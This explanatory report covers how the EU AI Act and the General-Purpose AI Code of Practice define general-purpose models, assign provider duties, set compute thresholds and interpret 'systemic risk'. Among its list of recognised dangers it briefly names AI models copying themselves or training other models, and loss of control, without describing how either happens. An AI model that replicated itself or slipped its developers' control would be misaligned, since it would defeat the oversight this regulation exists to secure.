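# How the EU identifies, manages and oversees systemic risks from general-purpose AI models

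## The law, the institutions and the basic terms

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, and are stricter for more dangerous uses. Chapter V instead regulates general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, however they are used. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most capable models must also deal with "systemic risks", roughly, large-scale harms tied to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

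### Models and systems

A model is a trained component made up of a large set of numerical parameters and the code to run it. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text. A system is something people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system with a chat window, user accounts and an OpenAI model running inside it. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

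The distinction between models and systems determines which rules apply, and to whom. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act's four levels of risk for systems, which range from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with little or no risk. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the firm is responsible for the tool as a high-risk system and the other company is responsible for the model. A company that builds a product on its own model has both sets of duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment generally gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of products built on a company's own model, even where the model and the system come from two companies in the same group.

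### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping until they reach the market.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test to help developers tell whether the rules apply. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or produce images or video from text.

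The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. A common rule of thumb for the usual kind of language model is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens. The billion-parameter figure comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models of at least that size, trained on large amounts of data, as general. During consultation the Commission had proposed a lower threshold, but it dropped that figure because the smallest models on its list of examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not think them representative of what the Act should cover.

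A model can pass both parts of the test and still not be a GPAI model. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It produces text and is well above the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it lacks generality if transcription is all it does competently. The same holds for a model that only composes songs from text prompts. Chess and weather models fail the test regardless of compute because they generate neither language nor images from text. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a GPAI model if it turns out to be broadly capable. This exception could matter more if developers learn to get more capability out of the same compute. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it may change the approach.

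### Who counts as a provider

The duties fall on the provider. This is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. If company A pays company B to build a model and then releases it, A is the provider. If A uploads its model to a repository that company C runs, the provider is still A, not C.

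"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A provider can do this through a download, a cloud service, a programming interface or a chatbot on a website. The European Commission interprets the term to also cover some purely internal use, where the company needs the model to provide a service to others or where its use affects people's rights in the EU. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

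Identifying the provider is harder when the supply chain starts outside the EU. Suppose an American developer gives its model to an American customer, who builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

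Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually do not take on a provider's duties. Under the indicative threshold, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 10^24 FLOP of further training, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. For the general duties, the new provider has to document only what it changed and the data it added.

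### Two layers of duty

Article 53 applies to GPAI models in general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including its architecture, training process and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the reservations of rightsholders who do not want their works used. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

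Article 55 places further obligations on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

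Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first layer's two documentation duties if they release the model under a genuinely free licence and publish its weights (the trained parameters), architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported in October that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder, and that the answer affects what the company owes under Article 53. The answer matters only if the model carries no systemic risk. Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. If Meta is right, the model very probably belongs in the second layer, and publishing the weights would not exempt the company from any of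 its documentation duties.

### The bodies involved

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) brings together representatives of the member states and helps judge whether codes of practice are adequate. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may carry systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, set up a pool of experts to advise on which models count as GPAI models and which of those carry systemic risk.

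Two international organisations work on the same problems through non-binding measures, and neither can fine a company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income democracies, runs a voluntary scheme in which AI developers report how they manage risks. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, works mainly through an ethical standard for AI that its member states adopted in 2021.

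### Law, guidelines and Code

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, and a provider that thinks the Commission has misinterpreted it can argue that there. A provider would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

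The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary and turns the broad wording of Articles 53 and 55 into concrete steps. For instance, Article 53 requires a provider to give documentation to the companies that build on its model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider following the Code normally supplies this documentation within 14 days of a request and keeps it for at least ten years. The Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one commitment each and apply to all GPAI providers. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

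Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts responsible for the Safety and Security chapter wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* reports that the text went through three drafts and missed its planned date of May 2025. It came out on 10 July 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply, the Commission issued an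 opinion that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

A company that signs the Code has simpler dealings with the regulator, because the AI Office concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code. The Commission may also treat a signatory's efforts as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. It promised that, in the first year, it would regard signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law. The Commission expects such a company to report its measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

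Signing the Code does not give a company immunity. One of the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act gives a stronger effect to harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it is assumed to comply with the matching duty unless shown otherwise. The Code is a stopgap until those standards exist, and following it is good evidence of compliance but does not create that presumption. The Court could also read Articles 53 and 55 more strictly than the Code's drafters did.

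### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. The Commission had named 28 in April. By September, eight of those, including Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the Code's coverage of the most capable models did not change.

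xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused outright to sign the Code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The official position is that the Code only helps providers meet duties they already have. That is formally correct, and the Code does not bind Meta, which did not sign it. But companies that have to compare their own measures with the Code's are still judged against it, so Kaplan's complaint has some force even for non-signatories. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. The Act binds all these companies if they place GPAI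 models on the EU market.

### The timetable

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives three dates after the Act's entry into force.

| Date | What changes for GPAI providers |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models that reach the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
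| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

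The extra time for older models can also cover later versions of them. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the initial training that builds a model's general abilities) as the same model. A provider that keeps improving a model from early 2025 without a new large pre-training run therefore keeps the later deadline. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models their work was for. All three were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply.

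## What counts as a systemic risk

The extra duties for the most capable models centre on "systemic risk", which is defined in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or foreseeable negative effects on safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended another definition in Article 3 and added two, but left this one unchanged.

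Article 3(2) defines "risk" itself as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A small chance of a catastrophe can therefore matter as much as a likely but milder harm. The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity, and the choice of formula can change the result. For example, multiplying the two makes a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths (100 expected deaths) twice as large a risk as a 50% chance of 100 deaths (50 expected deaths), but a rule that ignored anything below 5% would exclude the 1% risk altogether. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implies looking at severity first. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company allowed to choose its own method could pick the one that gets it lighter rules. Their paper deals with the rules for AI systems, but Article 3(2)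 applies to the whole Act.

### Specific to high-impact capabilities

High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models, so the term describes how a model compares with the frontier, not how much impact it has. Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises using "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the same definition, because readers may confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects.

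In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change as models improve. A model could therefore fall below that level because competitors released better ones, even if it had as many users as before and was just as dangerous. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) call this the "moving target problem" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*.

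The word "specific" is harder to define, and the same paper discusses three meanings. If it means that lesser models must not pose that category of risk at all, almost nothing qualifies, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation to some degree. If it means only that the risk comes from abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, almost everything qualifies. Hacker and colleagues choose a middle reading, in which a risk is specific if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models. For example, if an older model would give a would-be bioweapon maker a little help and a frontier model would give much more, the additional danger makes the risk systemic.

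This reading fits Article 3(2), because probability and severity both come in degrees. Oddly, it also means that a very high risk does not count if it is equally high in old and new models. Hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact, are an awkward example. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Chelli and colleagues on systematic reviews of research, which found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are old now, but the drop matters because errors are not specific to the frontier if better models make fewer of them. People may trust a better model more and so act on its remaining errors more often, but Hacker and colleagues accept that argument only as a "narrow road" to treating hallucinations as systemic.

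### Significant impact on the Union market

The definition requires a significant impact on the market, which can result from either reach or negative effects. It names no particular kind of harm for reach, but popularity alone is not enough, because a risk is by definition a possibility of harm.

The market requirement is hard to apply to negative effects because many of the listed harms are not mainly economic. For example, a chatbot that helped to rig an election would obviously damage democracy without obviously damaging trade. A narrow reading would count only economic or commercial effects. It has some support in the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that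 makes up the market, so a serious attack on those rights also affects the market. They concede that the wording does not settle the question, and they would delete the market requirement.

The broad reading seems better. The definition lists fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public health and safety, and those words would have little effect under a purely commercial test.

### Spread at scale across the value chain

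A model's flaws carry over into the products other companies build with it. If a model gives worse answers to questions written in a minority dialect, then a tutoring app, a legal search tool and a customer-service bot built on it may all do the same. Each product's developer may fix the problem or fail to notice it, but the problem originated in the model.

Article 3(65) does not make clear whether the risk, the negative effects or the impact on the market has to spread. The Code's drafters chose the impact. The choice makes no difference for a flaw that many products inherit, but it does for a pandemic, which spreads through people rather than software companies.

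### Recital 110 and the Code's characteristics

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the legislators' examples of systemic risks: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

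Recital 110 also lists dangers that international bodies had already identified, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control over physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and disinformation. The last item is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". As a rough guide to scale, harm can count without reaching the whole EU, though a city has far more people than an ordinary product defect would harm.

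Under the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capability and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life. It also depends on factors such as the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the developer releases it, and whether users can remove its safeguards. The same model can therefore pose a different level of risk as a downloadable file than as an online service.

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025), the chapter on safety and security divides the characteristics of a systemic risk into two groups. The "essential" characteristics repeat the three parts of Article 3(65). A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

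There are also six "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk increases with capability, or appears only at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- The damage is permanent or very hard to undo.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code sets no minimum number of contributing characteristics. These characteristics help a provider judge borderline cases, and a slow-moving risk can still be systemic. The chapter asks signatories to consider a wide range of possible harms, including harms to mental health, privacy, the environment and animals, before they decide which are systemic. Regardless of that decision, every signatory must assess four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful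 manipulation). Signatories are to interpret any ambiguity in Appendix 1 in good faith and in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, so the Code gives little support for reading the concept more broadly than Article 3(65) does.

### Systemic risk in finance

The term comes from banking, where it means something different. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The classic example is the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off further failures across the system. A bank could start such a cascade without being unusually large or sophisticated, because the spread depended on how it was connected to other banks and whether depositors elsewhere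 panicked.

A financial regulator therefore looks for anything that could bring down the system, whereas Article 3(65) covers the harm that one kind of component, the most capable models, could do. The definition doesn't require a chain of failures. A model that gave millions of people the same dangerous medical advice could pose a systemic risk even if no other institution failed as a result. Under the Code, chain reactions are only a contributing characteristic. Hacker and colleagues argue that this focus on single models contradicts decades of research on how interactions produce systemic failures.

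That objection to the term "systemic risk" is fair, and the EU could have used another. It applies less clearly to the policy, since a regulator has good reason to worry about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, whatever the danger is called.

"Systemic" has a third meaning in AI safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and uses "systemic" only for harms that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Help with a biological attack is a misuse risk in the report but a systemic risk under the AI Act. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups for the Code, so the two usages reflect different purposes more than a disagreement between experts.

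### Systemic risk on very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term. It applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 gives an open list of systemic risks, without a definition, under four headings: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and a group covering gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

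For a risk to count as systemic under the DSA, the platform's technology does not have to be advanced, and nobody has to show an effect on the market. Harmful content on a platform spreads from user to user, whereas the AI Act addresses risks that spread from a model to the products built on it. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better. Its approach does not depend on which models are the most advanced, which keeps changing, but its open list gives companies less warning of what the regulator will expect.

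The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) can both apply when a platform builds in a model. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X, where they then spread. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model embedded in a very large platform meets the corresponding AI Act duties through the DSA, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. For AI systems that are part of such a platform, the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 that the DSA assessment is the "first point of entry", while the AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if the platform's assessment covers the risks the model adds.

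The same amending law dealt with intimate images more directly by banning AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies however advanced the underlying model is, so regulators do not have to decide whether the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities".

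### High-risk systems

"High-risk" is a separate classification from "systemic risk", not a milder form of it. An AI system is classed as high-risk because of its use. It is either part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as helping judges to interpret the law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI and the law of damages, describes the difference as one of scope and timing, and links systemic risk to underlying capabilities that could have widespread effects before any specific deployment.

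An AI system can therefore be high-risk even if its underlying model carries no systemic risk in the Act's sense, as when a firm builds a recruitment tool on a small, old model. A model with systemic risk can also be used in a system that is not high-risk, such as a recipe app that runs on a frontier model.

General-purpose assistants may often be high-risk systems built on models with systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A company that offers a frontier chatbot under vague terms of service could then have to manage the model's systemic risks and also meet the high-risk rules for the product.

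Soon after the December 2023 political agreement on the Act, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) described the rules for these models as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. Kutterer saw the link between systemic risk and highly capable models as one of the agreement's difficulties.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

That link causes a problem inside the Act because Article 51, on its face, allows a model to be classified as a GPAI model with systemic risk even if nobody has shown that it poses a risk of the kind described in Article 3(65). According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model "shall be classified" this way if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 51 does not mention a significant impact on the market or spread across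 the value chain.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. Otherwise, they argue, an advanced model would be classified this way even if it had near-perfect safeguards. They would therefore read the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) into Article 51, so that a model must also pose a significant risk that can spread.

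Article 52(2) gives this view some support. It allows a provider whose model meets the requirement for notifying the Commission to argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This seems to imply that a very capable model can sometimes be free of systemic risk.

On the opposing reading, Article 51 settles the matter because "shall be classified" leaves little room for an unwritten extra condition. Recital 111, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, states that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The legislators thus inferred the risk from the capabilities and did not require separate proof. Under Recital 112, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, a model above the threshold for high-impact capabilities is likewise presumed to present systemic risks.

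Article 3(65) still has a purpose on this reading. Article 51 determines which models are covered, and Article 3(65) defines the risks their providers should look for. The exception in Article 52(2) also makes sense, because a provider can use it to show that its model is not at the frontier despite the large amount of compute used to train it.

The European Commission leans towards the classification reading. In its guidelines, it treats a model as classified as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51, and rejects the argument that safeguards remove a model from the group. The provider of a model with near-perfect safeguards must therefore keep assessing it, but can count the safeguards towards its duty to limit the risk. This is sensible, since someone may later find a way around the safeguards. The Commission does not fully settle the question, though, because it accepts that models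 with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions.

For very capable models, the classification reading is stronger. It follows the wording of Article 51, and a provider that relied on the alternative would be counting on a court to overrule the Commission.

The claim that high-impact capabilities are *necessary* has a different problem. The Commission may designate a model for having an equivalent impact, which suggests that a less capable but very widely used model could qualify. Yet under Article 3(65) every systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of such a model would have to look for risks specific to capabilities that its model may not have. In its questions and answers, the Commission cites Article 3(65) when it describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that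 have an equivalent impact", but the wording about equivalent impact is in Article 51, not in the definition.

Hacker and colleagues propose that the law define systemic risk without mentioning the frontier, and state separately which providers have the extra duties, for example by compute, benchmark scores or company size. A small company's model could then carry a systemic risk in principle, while the company remained exempt from those duties for practical reasons.

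### Four hard cases

The table applies the three parts of the definition to four situations. It uses the broad reading of "Union market" and treats a risk as specific if it is significantly higher at the frontier.

| Case | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Significant impact on the Union market | Spread across the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a widely used model below the frontier | Probably not met | Met | Met |
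| One person's catastrophic misuse | Met if frontier models help much more | Met | Doubtful if taken literally |
| Slow harm to public debate | Doubtful | Probably met, but hard to prove | Met |
| Many firms depending on one model | Doubtful | Met | Met |

**Bias below the frontier.** Suppose that thousands of companies use a cheap, two-year-old model to screen job applicants and loan requests, and it treats some ethnic groups worse than others. The bias seriously harms fundamental rights. It also distorts the labour and credit markets, so the case would also satisfy the economic reading of "Union market". Each product built on the model can pass the bias on.

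Discrimination is harder to classify because Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. In the research that Hacker and colleagues review, some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because companies use the most advanced models so widely. That argument supports including bias in a frontier model, but does little to support including bias in an old model that is popular because it is cheap. The Commission might designate the old model because of its impact, and the high-risk rules cover many recruitment and credit tools, but the old model's bias fits poorly under the definition in Article 3(65).

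A single misuse can be a systemic risk, for example if someone with little training uses a frontier model to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if the frontier model helped meaningfully more than older models or a search engine would have. The effect on public health would be enormous, even though only one person was involved. The Code treats disproportionate harm by a few people as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk.

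The value-chain requirement is better read as covering the spread of the dangerous capability, since anyone may be able to reach it through any product built on the model. A literal reading fits poorly because the disease itself spreads from person to person. Recital 110 and the Code both name biological weapons, so a reading that excluded them would be hard to defend. A single poisoning carried out with a chatbot's help would normally be too small in scale to count as a systemic risk.

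**Slow harm to public debate.** Over ten years, people get more and more of their political information from a few AI assistants, which subtly favour some views and occasionally make up facts. No single answer does much damage. The assistants reach people through search engines, phones and news apps, so it is easy to show that the harm can spread widely.

Whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities depends on how the harm arises. If it comes from skilful persuasion, the risk increases as newer models persuade better, but if it comes from factual errors and newer models make fewer of them, the risk may be falling. An impact on democratic processes, which Recital 110 mentions, is also hard to prove, because someone would have to separate the assistants' influence from that of television, social media and politicians. The Code's specified risk of harmful manipulation covers the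 "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which does not obviously include gradual harm that nobody intended. A signatory could still identify that harm through its wider search for risks. The case fits more easily under the DSA if the assistant is part of a very large platform, because the DSA's list of systemic risks includes effects on civic discourse.

**Dependence on one model.** If banks, hospitals and tax offices all build on the same model, its failure or a subtle error in a new version passes directly down the value chain to all of them. The impact comes from the model's reach. Of the four cases, this is the closest to systemic risk in finance.

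Even so, it is doubtful that the risk is specific to the model's advanced capabilities. An outage at a frontier developer is not obviously more likely or more harmful because its model is more capable, and an outage of an equally popular older model would cause the same disruption. The argument is stronger if organisations depend on the model *because* of its advanced capabilities, for instance if it runs complex operations on its own and no older model or member of staff could take over. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its survey of national rules. It counts dependence on a few providers as systemic only under certain conditions, including that the risk could impair all or part of a sector and that it arises from the AI systems themselves "rather than from market structure at large".

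The case is harder still if the firms use models from different developers that were trained on similar data and are prone to the same mistake. Each provider could examine its own model carefully and find nothing alarming. Article 55 places the duties on individual providers, so none of them would be responsible for the combined risk.

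## Which models are treated as carrying systemic risk

Under Article 51, a GPAI model is classified as a "GPAI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under Article 55. Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text of Article 51.

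The first route requires no decision. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider's duties begin as soon as the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the second route, they begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also have high-impact capabilities. If a developer matched the best models using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply, but the model would still meet the first condition, so the provider would have to fulfil the Article 55 duties. The provider would not have to notify the Commission, because the guidelines name only two events that currently trigger a notification: passing 10^25 FLOP, and making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to learn of the model some other way, such as from published test results.

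### Working out the compute

The guidelines accept the 6ND rule of thumb (six times parameters times training tokens) for large language models that use all their parameters on every token. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The smaller model would pass the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens and the larger one after about 4 trillion.

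Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable even if the true figure turns out to be 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects a provider that close to the threshold to monitor its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

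### What counts as training compute

The Act applies the 10^25 threshold to cumulative compute. The Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded data |
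| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose problems | No |
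| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 405-billion-parameter model uses about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 4.6 trillion tokens. If those tokens were part of the 15 trillion used to train the 70-billion-parameter model above, the compute used to generate them would bring that model's total to the threshold without making it any larger.

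The Commission says its list of exceptions may change. The Commission's page dates the guidelines 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown dates them 18 July 2026. The difference could be a mistake or a sign of a revision, so a provider close to any of these limits should check the current text.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Because developers allocate computing time long before they use it, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission expects them to notify it, so the two weeks can run out before the model exists. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain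 how the provider reached it.

A provider can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risk. It cannot rely on safeguards to show this, so its realistic argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. The provider must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

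The timing makes a rebuttal harder, because a provider that notifies before training has only forecasts to show. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes predicting capabilities from scaling laws, the observed regularities that link compute to performance, as "still elusive". A provider with a disappointing model would have much better evidence after training it.

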